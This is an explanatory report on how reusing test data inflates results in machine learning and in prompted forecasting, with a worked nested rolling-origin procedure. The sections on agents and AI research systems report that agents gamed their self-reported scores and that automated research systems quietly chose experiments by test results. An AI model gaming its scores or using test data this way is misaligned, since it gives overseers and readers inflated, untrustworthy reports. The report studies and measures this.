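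Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Sampling error can't explain drops of this size, so either years of tuning on the old images had inflated the scores on them, an effect Recht and colleagues call the adaptivity gap, or the new images were slightly harder.

They separated these explanations by comparing models. The later models had more years of tuning behind them, so if tuning had caused the drop, they should have lost the most. In fact they lost less. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Across all the CIFAR-10 models,

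new accuracy ≈ 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

so a point gained on the old images was worth about 1.7 points on the new ones. On ImageNet it was worth 1.11. The rankings hardly moved either. The leading ImageNet model dropped to third, and AlexNet, in 64th place, stayed there. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were harder, and they could recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest pictures they had collected.

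This is good evidence that the rankings were sound, but weaker evidence that the accuracy figures were. If tuning had raised every model's old accuracy by two points, the line would sit lower with the same slope. A harder test can also spread models further apart, which could hide a small upward bias in the old accuracy figures that grew over the years.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) studied competitions on Kaggle, a machine learning competition website, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. Kaggle normally splits each test set at random into a public part and a private part, so the private part is usually no harder than the public one. Competitors see their public score after each submission, and their private score decides the winner at the end. With a random split, a consistent gap in favour of the public score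 suggests tuning on the public part.

The study covers 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. The largest competition scored by accuracy had 35,247 submissions, and their public and private accuracies were almost identical. The effect of tuning should be largest among the best submissions, so Roelofs and colleagues also looked at the top 10% in the four largest accuracy competitions. Two of the four had gaps of about one percentage point between public and private accuracy, and in one of those the private score was higher. A stricter statistical test found more gaps than chance would produce, especially among top submissions, but the gaps were small.

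Five of the 34 accuracy competitions had larger gaps. One had a split that wasn't properly random. Three had tiny public or private test sets, of 90, 100 and 209 examples. The fifth had about 4,000 brain recordings, but from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues set these five aside as outliers and tentatively suggest a minimum of 10,000 test examples. The outliers may be the most relevant cases for forecasting, because 4,000 recordings from seven people are much like 4,000 overlapping windows from seven series.

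*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also found that public and private scores generally move together, though with considerable variance. Roelofs and colleagues left open whether the result holds for regression, where the answer is a number, as in forecasting.

### Why so little went wrong

The size of the test sets explains much of how far reuse has distorted results. Accuracy measured on n independent examples has a standard deviation σ of at most 0.5/√n, which is 0.1 percentage points for the 249,344 public examples in the largest competition. If all 35,247 submissions had been equally good and fixed in advance, the best score would overstate true accuracy by at most about 0.46 points on average, using the bound σ√(2 ln K) for K submissions. With 90 examples and 1,000 submissions, the limit is nearly 20 points.

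Competitors choose new submissions after seeing how earlier ones scored. In the worst case, this kind of search can produce an error on the order of σ√(k/n), which would be around 19 points if one determined team had made all 35,247 submissions. No error near that size occurred, so competitors must have used their scores mostly to find better models, which is easier than working out the hidden answers.

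The models also resembled each other. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that many competitors used the same standard software, and when models make the same mistakes, their scores differ less by chance. Each submission was also judged by its average over the whole public test set, so competitors could not pick a different model for each example according to which had scored best on it.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) proposes that the gap stays small when an AI agent does the searching because a result with a short description can't overfit much. This agrees with Russo and Zou's bound. A description of b bits can pick out at most 2^b candidates, so the information I in their bound can't exceed b × ln 2. One short prompt for 10,000 windows therefore can't contain much information about their outcomes, though 10,000 separate choices, one for each window, could.

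### Publishing the best of 27

Kaggle computes every competitor's final score on data that gave no feedback during the search. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) describes a leaderboard without this protection. On Chatbot Arena, users see answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine each model's score. The study found that some companies could test many variants of a model privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google had 10 private models on the site between January and March 2025.

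To see how much luck this involves, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069. The margins of error were about 21 points either way, so a 17-point difference is unsurprising, but it was enough for four other models to rank between the copies.

Those margins imply a standard deviation of about 11 points. By the optimism formula, the best of 27 identical models would then score about 22 points too high on average. The gain from real variants should be larger because some are truly better, and that part of the gain is legitimate. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models scoring between them.

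The simulations are less helpful because the reported figures conflict. A summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. But the result for the identical copies doesn't depend on the simulations. Several of the researchers also work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges.

The rankings on Kaggle and ImageNet changed little despite heavy reuse of the test data, but a ranking is much less reliable when one company enters the best of 27 variants and another enters its only model. The same problem arises when researchers tune their own method more than the baselines. Scoring the published variant only on votes cast after the company chose it would remove the gain due to luck and keep the real improvement.

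### When agents do the searching

AI agents can now run the whole search themselves. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests such agents on 75 past Kaggle competitions, where an agent earns a medal by beating a set share of the human competitors. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) used 22 of these competitions to study how agents choose among their own solutions. Each agent had 24 hours to write, cross-validate and improve programs, and then submitted the solution with the best validation score.

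For one agent, AIDE, the medal rate implied by its validation scores kept rising throughout the 24 hours, while its actual medal rate on the test data levelled off and then fell slightly. The search was increasingly finding solutions that did better only on the validation data. This overfitting wasted some of the agents' effort but didn't inflate their reported medal rates, because the agents never saw the test scores.

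Toledo and colleagues then measured how much agents would gain if they searched as before but picked their final solution by test score. Their medal rates rose by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the search method. The best rates without test scores were around 47%. Selection leakage at the last step alone could therefore greatly overstate an agent's performance.

Toledo and colleagues interpret this gain as evidence of systematic overfitting, but part of it is probably due to luck in the test data, as with any oracle. The flat test curve is better evidence of overfitting.

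This gain and the much smaller gaps of about one point on Kaggle are measured differently, so their sizes can't be compared directly. A tiny improvement in accuracy can decide a medal when many competitors have similar scores. The top score is very close to the median in three of the 22 competitions, according to MLE-bench's list of known issues. The oracle also chooses separately for each competition, so adding competitions would not average out the luck.

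*AIRA_2* (2026) follows up this work and attributes the gap between validation and test scores to agents gaming their self-reported scores and using the same validation data both to guide the search and to make the final choice. Noise from running the programs makes the scores even less reliable.

Other kinds of leak also affect the MLE-bench leaderboard. In April 2026, the top two entries, with medal rates of 78% and 63%, were the only two marked for using leaked test labels. The best unmarked entry had 61%. This is feature leakage, because some competition files accidentally contain the answers, and the remedy is to fix the files.

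### A direct test of selection by test score

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two systems for selection leakage. The systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, run experiments and write up the results as a paper. Each produces several candidate experiments and uses a language model to decide which to pursue or report.

Luo and colleagues gave this step five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test results. They then reversed the test results, so that the candidate with the best validation result had the worst test result, and left everything else unchanged. A system that ignored test results would choose as before. The table shows how often each system chose the candidates with the best and worst validation results, in 200 trials per condition.

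| System and candidate chosen | Original test results | Reversed test results |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, best on validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory, worst on validation | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2, best on validation | 82% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2, worst on validation | 0% | 49% |

Both systems relied on the test results, and The AI Scientist v2 relied on them heavily. Neither had trained on the test data, so an auditor checking only for that would have found no fault. The experiment shows that the systems select by test score, but not how much this inflates the results in their papers. A newer language model might not fix the problem, because it would still have access to the test results when choosing.

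The fault was hard to detect from the finished papers. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to judge whether a project had reported only its most favourable test results. Given only the paper, the model caught 32% of the affected projects and wrongly flagged 25% of the others. Given the logs and code as well, it caught 67% and wrongly flagged 27%.

### Choosing the datasets

The closest evidence from forecasting is about the choice of datasets. Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, ran 13 forecasting methods, from simple statistical rules to neural networks, on 13 benchmark datasets. For each method, they looked for the small set of datasets that made it rank highest.

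With four datasets, the number the paper describes as typical of published studies, 46% of the methods could come first and 77% could come in the top three. With three datasets, the figures were 54% and 92%. With six, 77% could still reach the top three. Informer, a neural network that ranked anywhere from first to last on individual datasets, could come first on a well-chosen set of five.

These percentages show what a researcher could achieve by cherry-picking datasets, not how often researchers do it. Roque and colleagues count an unrepresentative set of datasets as cherry-picking even if it came about by chance. They estimate that using six datasets instead of three cuts the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%.

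Choosing datasets distorts results differently from choosing prompts. If a method has an error of 0.30 on a favourable dataset, that may be the error to expect on more data from the same source, but it doesn't show that the method is good in general. If a researcher picks a prompt by its test error, the result is too favourable even for that one dataset. A study can easily do both by trying several prompts on every dataset and then reporting only the datasets where the best prompt won.

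### What carries over to prompted forecasts

None of these studies measured selection leakage from prompts in forecasting, so its likely size has to come from comparing conditions.

| Setting | Data behind the score | Candidates | Choices made | Feedback during the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recht and colleagues | Thousands of images | Years of published models | One model per test set | Test accuracy, used by people |
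| Roelofs and colleagues | Usually thousands of examples | 1,000 to 35,000 submissions | One model per test set | Public score, used mostly by people |
| Singh and colleagues | Votes, with margins of about 20 points | Up to 27 variants | One model per release | Private scores |
| Toledo and colleagues | 22 competitions | All solutions found in 24 hours | One per competition | Validation score, used by an agent |
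| Luo and colleagues | 10,000 artificial examples | 5 experiments | One per project | Test score, used by an agent |
| Roque and colleagues | 13 datasets | Hundreds of possible sets | One set per method | None |
| Prompted forecasting | Often a few dozen separate windows | Several prompts, or rounds of a loop | One per dataset, or one per window | Errors or true values, often used by a model |

The reassuring results from 2019 apply best when a researcher chooses one prompt for a whole dataset and scores it on very many independent windows. Forecasting benchmarks contain fewer such windows than their length suggests. ETTh1, the electricity transformer series, has 17,420 hourly readings. A test on the last fifth of them covers 3,484 hours, or only 36 separate windows of 96 steps. The suggested minimum of 10,000 examples came from classification and isn't a rule for forecasts, but 36 is far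 below it.

Even so, using 36 windows may keep the distortion small. In the earlier invented example of five equally good prompts, choosing one prompt based on 36 independent windows would make the reported error about 3% too low, compared with 20% when choosing separately for every window. The 2019 studies give no evidence that the distortion is small when choosing separately, because nobody in them chose a model separately for each example.

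The correlation between errors is harder to compare. Rewordings of one prompt for one model may give nearly identical forecasts, in which case luck can affect the best score even less than on Kaggle. Luck can have more effect when the prompts differ in number format or added noise, or when the same prompt is rerun. A researcher who kept the errors of all the prompts can measure this correlation.

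The finding about private variants applies directly to choosing forecasting prompts, because it requires only a noisy score and an unequal number of tries. The experiment on AI research systems suggests a risk in refinement loops, where a model that can see test errors when it chooses a prompt will probably use them, even if no one asked it to. The size of that effect doesn't carry over, because those systems were choosing among whole experiments, not prompts.

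Recht and colleagues also suggest a useful check. A rise in a prompt's error on later data doesn't prove that its earlier error was too low, because the series may have become harder to forecast. Comparing the prompt with the rejected ones helps to distinguish these explanations. In the shop example, prompt 2 had an error of 3 in the months used to choose it and averaged 6 over the next six months, while the average error of the other four prompts fell from 6.5 to about 5.1. The later months were no harder in general, so prompt 2 had probably been lucky.

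## Whether past errors identify a good prompt

A forecaster who can't use test outcomes has to choose a prompt by its past errors, which can be misleading, as they were for prompt 2. If past errors do identify good prompts, choosing by them loses little accuracy compared with choosing by test error. Otherwise, much of the gain that papers attribute to prompt search was never available to anyone making real forecasts.

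Most of the evidence comes from prompts for answering questions, and some comes from choosing among conventional forecasting models. Very little of it concerns prompts for numerical series.

### Five examples to choose by

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) ran the first experiment on this question in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*. Language models can learn a task from a few solved examples in the prompt, but researchers who had praised this ability had often used many more examples to choose the prompt. Perez and his co-authors measured how well the models do when researchers must also choose the prompt using only the same few examples.

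They tested nine models, the largest being GPT-3, on 41 kinds of fact, such as where a person was born. Each kind of fact had up to 16 candidate prompts (12 on average) and five solved examples. They scored the prompts in two ways. Cross-validation puts four of the examples in the prompt, records the probability that the model gives to the correct answer for the fifth, and repeats this for each example in turn. The other criterion, minimum description length, goes through the examples in order and predicts each answer a from its question q and the examples before it:

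description length = −[ log p(a₁ | q₁) + log p(a₂ | q₂, example 1) + … + log p(a₅ | q₅, examples 1 to 4) ]

A low total means that the prompt makes the answers easy to predict.

Both criteria did only slightly better than a random pick. They closed 20 to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best one, and their choices were 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the best. With the largest model, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% by chance. For most of the models, its choice beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time, and in about a quarter of cases it lowered accuracy by around 13%. Neither more computation nor more examples (up to 40) clearly helped.

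Perez and colleagues concluded that earlier work had greatly overestimated what models can learn from a few examples. But the gap between the selected prompts and the best prompt is probably smaller than they reported, because they seem to have used the same 120 test examples both to pick the best prompt and to measure its accuracy. If 12 prompts all had a true accuracy of 50%, and their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the best would appear about 5 points better than the average by luck alone. Luck can't explain the whole gap, since the worst prompts were far below average. It also doesn't affect the finding that selection barely beat picking a prompt at random.

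### Newer models and larger validation sets

Selection works much better with more data. In *Hyperband-based Bayesian Optimization for Black-box Prompt Selection*, Schneider, Wistuba and colleagues (2025) prepared 250 prompts for each of ten tasks and tested them on three models, including Claude 3 Haiku. They rescaled the errors so that the best of the 250 prompts scored 0 and the worst scored 1. The prompts chosen by their search method averaged 0.029 on the validation data and 0.150 on the test data. Even picking the prompt with the lowest validation error from 25 random ones gave 0.214 on the test data. Choosing by past error therefore found a good prompt, though usually not the best one.

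One of these tasks, a set of school maths problems, had 1,319 validation examples. When Schneider and colleagues cut that number to ten, the prompt with the lowest validation error could have a test error much higher than the best. This was still true to some extent with 50 or 100 examples. If a prompt's true accuracy is 50%, its measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points on ten examples, 5 on 100 and 1.4 on 1,319.

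Current models show a similar pattern. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) had an optimiser rewrite the prompts of a GPT-5.4 system that writes reports with citations, and keep the version that scored best on 24 validation tasks. Over three runs, the score (from 0 to 1) rose by an average of 0.213 on those tasks and by about half as much, 0.107, on 500 tasks about other topics. Scores on the 500 tasks improved in every run. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 edited prompts gained an average of 7.9 percentage points on validation data and 5.2 on test data.

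These results are more encouraging than the founding experiment, possibly in part because the models are newer. The prompts being compared may also differ more in quality than paraphrases do, because an optimiser that reads a model's mistakes can write prompts that correct them. The number of candidates also matters. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) compared optimisers that always accept the latest rewrite with others that first check rewrites on validation data. Checking five rewrites at each step gave significantly better prompts, while checking one made no significant difference. At least in that setting, validation helped mainly by finding an unusually good prompt among several, and less by rejecting bad ones.

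### Choosing a forecasting model on 70% of a series

In the forecasting study by Cerqueira and colleagues, ten evaluation methods rarely picked the best of 50 models, but the models they picked were usually almost as accurate. The results for five of the methods show when this was not the case. These methods used only the first 70% of each series, and the loss is the percentage by which the chosen model's error on the last 30% exceeded the best model's error.

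| How the method estimates each model's error | Picked the best model | Loss, all series | Loss, series under 1,000 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive blocks, each forecast from all earlier ones | 9% | 0.28% | 1.39% |
| Cross-validation on unbroken blocks | 10% | 0.29% | 1.34% |
| Cross-validation on shuffled values | 9% | 0.32% | 1.30% |
| Ten randomly placed test periods | 8% | 0.35% | 1.40% |
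| A single split into earlier and later values | 7% | 0.58% | 2.25% |

The single split did worst, especially on short series. This matters for prompts because Gruver and colleagues used a single validation window to choose the settings for LLMTime. The other methods differed little, and even shuffling the values, which breaks their order in time, did little harm to the choice of model. Shuffling can still give a poor estimate of the chosen model's error.

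The losses in the table are medians, and on some series every method lost far more. Even the "short" series would be long for someone like the shop analyst, since nearly all the series in the study had at least 500 values. The comparison also leaves out the loss from a random pick, which might have been small too if most of the models were nearly tied.

In tests by Fildes and Petropoulos, choosing a method for each series by past errors was also hardly better than using one method for all of them.

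### How often the winner changes

Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, measured how much the ranking of prompts depends on the questions used to test them. They wrote 20 prompts for maths problems and 20 for a general-knowledge test, and ran them on three small open models. For each model and task, they ranked the prompts on five random subsets of 50 questions, five of 100 and five of 200. The models always gave their most probable answer, so none of the changes in ranking came from randomness in the answers.

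A rank correlation of 1 means that the prompts have the same order on two subsets, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. Averaged over the six combinations of model and task, the correlation rose from 0.53 with 50 questions to 0.79 with 200. But the winning prompt was hardly more stable on the larger subsets. The most frequent winner came first on 40% of the 50-question subsets and 43% of the 200-question subsets, where the lowest possible value is 20%. In one case, five subsets of 200 questions had five different winners.

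Du and colleagues explain that the ranking is unstable mostly among prompts with similar accuracy, while clearly bad prompts stay at the bottom. A forecaster can therefore use past errors to rule out bad prompts long before those errors are reliable enough to pick the best one.

They also tried a more cautious rule, which lowers a prompt's score if its results vary between subsets:

lower confidence bound = mean score − z × (standard deviation / √K)

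K is the number of subsets, and z, which they set to 1, controls the size of the penalty. To test the rule, they used four of the subsets to choose a prompt, measured its accuracy on the fifth, and repeated this with each subset left out in turn. They compared the results with those from choosing the prompt with the highest mean.

They report that the cautious rule always matched or beat the simple one on maths problems, but in their own figures it did worse in two of nine cases. Over both tasks, it was better in six cases, worse in four and equal in eight. Its accuracy was 0.4 percentage points higher on average, but would be slightly lower without the one case in which accuracy rose from 22.8% to 31.2%.

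Perez and colleagues had already tried a similar penalty with the largest GPT-3. The chosen prompt beat the average prompt 51% of the time with the penalty and 50% without it. These results are probably weak because a standard deviation estimated from a few scores is very noisy, so the penalty partly replaces luck in the average score with luck in the estimated standard deviation.

### Why the validation winner disappoints

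The most basic problem is that forecasters have few separate windows. In the earlier invented example, the error on one window had a standard deviation of 0.10 and the errors of different prompts had a correlation of 0.5, so the difference between two prompts' errors also had a standard deviation of 0.10. The table shows how often the better of two prompts would have the lower average error.

| True difference in MAE | 3 windows | 36 windows | Windows needed for 90% |
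|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 76% | 99% | 11 |
| 0.02 | 64% | 88% | 42 |
| 0.01 | 57% | 73% | 165 |

Halving the difference between two prompts quadruples the number of windows needed to detect it. But a forecaster who can't collect 165 windows to detect a difference of 0.01 loses little accuracy by choosing the worse prompt.

Collecting more windows usually means going further back in time, and the series may have changed since then. If the shop starts selling online, a hint about seasonal sales that helped for years may begin to mislead the model. *TextReg* (2026) describes the same problem in other language tasks, where an optimised prompt can still work on new examples of the original task but do worse once the task shifts. A forecaster therefore has to balance using a few recent windows, which give noisy errors, against using many old ones, which may favour the wrong prompt.

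Random model output adds more noise, as the changing ranking of Yin and colleagues' settings showed. Newer models' answers also vary between runs. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) scores GPT-5.1's forecasts of real events with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Averaging ten runs per question lowered the score from 0.152 to 0.142. If the runs were independent, a fall of that size implies that a single run typically differed from the model's average answer by about 10 percentage points. Rerunning each prompt reduces only the noise from random output.

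A search can also fit a prompt too closely to one validation split. *BayesPO* (2026) describes an optimiser that used six examples per task. On one task, it added a very specific length limit, which probably suited those six examples, and test accuracy fell from 81% to 49%. On another, the optimised prompt scored 63%, compared with 10% for a prompt from an earlier method. The score being optimised improved in both cases, so it did not reveal the failure.

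Lumer and colleagues found a more obvious kind of overfitting in their winning prompt, nearly half of which was a list of training questions with their answers. But they attribute the inflated validation score mainly to choosing the prompt by a noisy score on only 24 tasks, because the prompt gained only 0.090 on the questions it listed, about the same as on new topics, and the gap between validation and test gains ranged from 0.034 to 0.160 over the three runs.

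In a further experiment, the optimiser received a single overall score instead of separate comments on each aspect of the reports. The result on new tasks went from a gain of 0.075 to a loss of 0.021. Each version had only two runs, but the result is a reason to be cautious about refinement loops whose only feedback is an MAE.

### Averaging the forecasts

A forecaster who can't tell which prompt is best can use all of them and average their forecasts. Write f₁ to f_K for the forecasts from K prompts, f̄ for their average and y for the true value. Then at every step

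|f̄ − y| ≤ ( |f₁ − y| + … + |f_K − y| ) / K

so the MAE of the average forecast can't exceed the average MAE of the prompts, which is the error to expect from a random pick. Averaging worked well for the shop analyst because some of her prompts forecast too high and others too low. If they had all been too high, averaging would have gained nothing over a random pick. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) uses a similar argument for the Brier score, and reports that simple averages of independent forecasts did far better than single ones.

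This guarantee requires no past outcomes, so averaging a list of prompts fixed in advance can't cause selection leakage. The average isn't guaranteed to match the best prompt, although it sometimes does. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, a reply to Perez and colleagues, Schick and Schütze (2021) combined 23 handwritten prompts for each of three text-classification tasks, with no validation data. The combination was more accurate than the best single prompt, and four prompts did nearly as well as 23. Adding nonsense prompts until they outnumbered the good ones barely reduced accuracy. But Schick and Schütze also trained a model on the prompts' combined answers to unlabelled texts, which helped even with only one prompt, so averaging explains only part of the result.

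The evidence from forecasting events is positive but less clear. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied 70 forecasters, each a combination of model, prompt and available information. They divided the forecasters into 16 comparison groups, some of them overlapping. In each group they combined pairs that excluded the strongest forecaster, using weights learned on separate data. In 11 groups, at least one pair matched or beat the strongest forecaster. But with about 70 pairs per group, a few would look good by luck, so this doesn't show that anyone could have picked the right pair beforehand. The strongest forecaster also benefited from luck, because they identified it by its test score. Adding more forecasters did not consistently help.

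On numerical series, a simple average can do badly if one of the forecasts is very poor. *REATS* (2026) tested small forecasting models, one of which had a mean squared error of 1.67. The simple average of all the models had an error of 0.317, worse than the best single model, while an average weighted using training data had an error of 0.135. Past errors were useful here because the models differed so much. Taking the median of the forecasts can also limit the damage from one bad prompt, and it doesn't require known outcomes.

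The main evidence against averaging comes from *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), in which language models and people ranked new business ventures by their prospects. Combined rankings rarely beat the best single evaluator, and including weak evaluators often made them worse. But nobody knew which evaluator was best until the results came in, so a fairer comparison for a forecaster would be with the evaluator that had done best in an earlier round.

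### Keeping a fixed default

The simplest alternative is to write one sensible prompt and keep using it. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested how much accuracy this loses. They compared a plain request for a probability with 37 more elaborate versions, such as asking the model to reason in steps or to start with how often similar events happen. Four models answered 100 questions about real events with each prompt.

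In the preregistered main analysis, no elaborated prompt was significantly better than the plain prompt. Two were significantly worse, including one that asked for Bayesian reasoning. The largest improvement in the Brier score was 0.014, from an average of about 0.21. A simpler analysis found small but significant gains for three prompts.

Schoenegger and colleagues then combined the more promising elaborations and tested them on the same 100 questions, adding two reasoning models. Reusing the questions should have favoured the combinations, because their parts had been chosen for scoring well on those questions, which was partly luck. But no combination was significantly better than the plain prompt after correction for the number of comparisons. Telling the model to start from how often similar events happen had improved the score by 0.011, as had telling it to reason in steps, but combining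 the two instructions gave no improvement. A prompt written by experienced human forecasters did significantly worse than the plain one.

This is good evidence for using a plain default prompt when the alternatives differ only in wording. However, it comes from older models answering yes-or-no questions, and it doesn't extend to number format. There, a forecaster should at least check that the default suits the model.

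A default can also include advice that has worked elsewhere. Lumer and colleagues removed the memorised answers from their winning prompt and kept only its general rules, such as supporting each claim with its own citation. On 100 new tasks, this shorter prompt achieved 57% of the full prompt's gain over the original, but with so few tasks its improvement could be due to chance. They suggest that people could write such rules by hand instead of running a search, although a search produced the rules they tested.

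## Nested splits and rolling origins for choosing prompts

A forecaster can test how well she chooses prompts by going back to an earlier date, choosing a prompt as she would have then, and recording how well it forecasts the next few values. Repeating this from successive dates combines a rolling origin with nested evaluation, since she uses inner windows to choose each prompt and later outer windows to score it.

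### The procedure

1. Before running anything, write down the candidate prompts, the error measure, all the origins and the rule for choosing. Include a rule for ties, such as taking the simpler prompt.
2. At the first outer origin, list the inner origins that are at least H steps earlier, so that all the outcomes of their forecasts are known.
3. Forecast from each inner origin with every prompt, showing the model only the history up to that inner origin. Average the errors of each prompt.
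4. Choose the prompt with the lowest average, and freeze the whole configuration, including the model version, number format and sampling settings.
5. Forecast the next H values once, using the history up to the outer origin.
6. When the outcomes arrive, record the error. Do not rerun the forecast or change the prompt, however large the error is.
7. Move to the next outer origin, where the values just scored may join the inner windows, and repeat from step 2. At the end, average the recorded errors.

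In symbols, let E(k, s) be the MAE of prompt k on the window that follows origin s. At outer origin T, the procedure chooses the prompt k(T) with the lowest average of E(k, s) over the inner origins available at T. With M outer origins,

nested error = (1/M) × [ E(k(T₁), T₁) + … + E(k(T_M), T_M) ]

The inner errors determine k(T) but are not included in the average. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives the equivalent formula for ordinary cross-validation and notes that the chosen configuration may differ between outer folds.

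### Thirty-six months of sales

Suppose the shop analyst now has 36 months of sales. She uses outer origins at months 24, 27, 30 and 33, and inner origins every three months from month 12. The table shows each prompt's average error on the inner windows, then the chosen prompt's error on the next three months. The inner errors before month 24 and the error for months 34 to 36 are invented.

| Outer origin | Inner windows | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Chosen | Error recorded |
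|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4 | 5.50 | 5.00 | 6.50 | 7.50 | 5.17 | 2 | 3 |
| 27 | 5 | 5.40 | 4.60 | 6.60 | 7.60 | 5.33 | 2 | 7 |
| 30 | 6 | 5.50 | 5.00 | 6.17 | 7.33 | 5.28 | 2 | 5 |
| 33 | 7 | 5.29 | 5.00 | 6.14 | 7.29 | 4.95 | 5 | 6 |

Her nested error of 5.25 estimates the error of her whole procedure, which is to compare these five prompts on all complete past windows and use the best. It isn't the error of prompt 2 or prompt 5 alone, since both contributed to it. If she follows the same procedure at month 36, she should quote 5.25 as the estimated error for months 37 to 39, whichever prompt she ends up using. The estimate may be slightly pessimistic, because she will have more inner windows at month 36 than she had at any of the four outer origins.

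To see what the search achieved, she could also run the other four prompts from month 33. Suppose prompts 1 to 4 have errors of 5, 4, 7 and 6 there. Over the four outer windows, the expected error would then be 5.5 for a random pick, compared with an error of 4.75 for using prompt 2 in every window and 3.5 for using the best prompt for each window in hindsight. Her search did slightly better than a random pick but slightly worse than using prompt 2 in every window.

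Four scores are too few to establish even that. Their standard deviation is 1.7, so if they are independent, a 95% confidence interval for their mean runs from about 2.5 to 8. Nesting removes the optimism, but an estimate from such a short test is still imprecise.

A design that needs less computation chooses a configuration once and then scores it many times. *Machine Learning and Time-Series Foundation Models for Day-Ahead Electricity Forecasting* (2026) applies this design to a university building. One of the models, TimesFM, keeps its pretrained weights, so the only choice is how much history to give it. The researchers chose this on 90 daily windows up to early February 2024, then kept it fixed for 57 daily forecasts. The average error over those 57 days describes only one configuration in one late winter. The researchers would have to repeat the choice at other times of year to learn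 how well it goes then.

### Counting the model calls

The analyst's four outer origins have 4, 5, 6 and 7 inner windows, or 22 altogether. Running five prompts on each inner window takes 110 model calls, and the four outer forecasts bring the total to 114.

But most of those calls repeat earlier ones. A forecast from month 12 with prompt 3 depends only on the prompt, the model and the first 12 months, so the analyst can store it and reuse it at every outer origin. There are seven different inner origins, from month 12 to month 30. Running the five prompts from each one gives 35 forecasts, which already include the outer forecasts from months 24, 27 and 30. She needs one more, from month 33, for a total of 36.

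With K prompts, M outer origins and w inner windows at the first of them, the counts are:

without storage: K × [ M × w + M(M − 1)/2 ] + M

with storage: K × (w + M − 1) + 1

The first grows with the square of M and the second only in proportion to M. With 36 outer origins instead of four, they come to 3,906 and 196 calls. (These formulas assume that inner and outer origins are both H steps apart.)

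Ordinary nested cross-validation can rarely save computation this way, because each fit uses a different part of the data and one fit can't replace another. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) gives the number of fits as outer folds × inner folds × configurations, so five outer folds, five inner folds and 50 configurations need 1,250 fits. A prompted model needs no fitting, so nesting takes unusually little computation, at least until the provider updates the model and the stored forecasts no longer match what it would produce.

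A refinement loop loses most of the saving because it writes new prompts at each outer origin, and those prompts have no forecasts for the earlier windows. Suppose the loop starts from the same prompt each time and writes four more, testing all five on every inner window. Only the starting prompt's forecasts can be reused, which saves 15 calls. The loop needs 99 forecasts instead of 36, plus 16 calls to the refiner.

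Each outer origin needs its own run of the loop, restricted to what was known then. A single run at month 33 can't replace these runs, because its prompts would be written with knowledge of sales up to month 33, including the months that a test from month 24 is supposed to score.

In a refinement loop, the inner errors of later prompts also tend to be too low, because the refiner has seen the inner outcomes. This does not bias the outer score, but it can lead to a poor choice of prompt. A forecaster with enough history can give the refiner the older inner windows and keep the latest windows for choosing among its prompts.

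### Overlapping windows and short series

*Greykite* (2022), which describes LinkedIn's forecasting library, recommends moving the origin one step at a time for the most comprehensive evaluation. This would give the analyst 10 outer windows instead of four, but she would need 98 stored forecasts instead of 36. The extra origins would show whether a prompt's success depended on exactly where its history ended. The windows would overlap, so a confidence interval would have to allow for this, for example by resampling whole blocks of neighbouring windows.

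The analyst should also split the series before building the windows. Otherwise the forecast from month 23 could become an inner window for outer origin 24, even though it covers months 25 and 26.

Early inner windows can mislead when a series is short. At month 12 the model has seen each calendar month only once, so it has little data for using a hint about seasonal sales. A prompt with that hint may lose for a reason that no longer applies at month 33. Cerqueira and colleagues tested whether it helps to discard the first 40% of the validation blocks. On series with fewer than 1,000 values, this made no difference when they chose models by average error, but it cut the loss from 1.44% to 1.30% when they chose by average rank. On longer series it made the choice slightly worse. Trimming is worth considering for short series, but there is little evidence for it.

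*fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, requires at least 2H + 1 past values for the first window. For the analyst that would be seven months, too few to show a yearly pattern. She might instead start at month 24 and accept fewer windows, or use the average of all five forecasts, which leaves every window free for testing.

### Choosing across many series

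A chain with 200 shops has an advantage over a single shop because it can compare prompts across all of them. Splitting the data by time is enough to estimate how well its procedure will forecast the same shops next quarter, but the chain should also hold out whole shops if it wants to know how well the procedure will forecast shops that have yet to open.

*Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes a nested version of this. Each outer fold sets some series aside for the final score and uses the most recent values of the remaining series to choose the settings. The series set aside are not used for training or tuning. The chain could choose a prompt using 160 shops and score it on the other 40.

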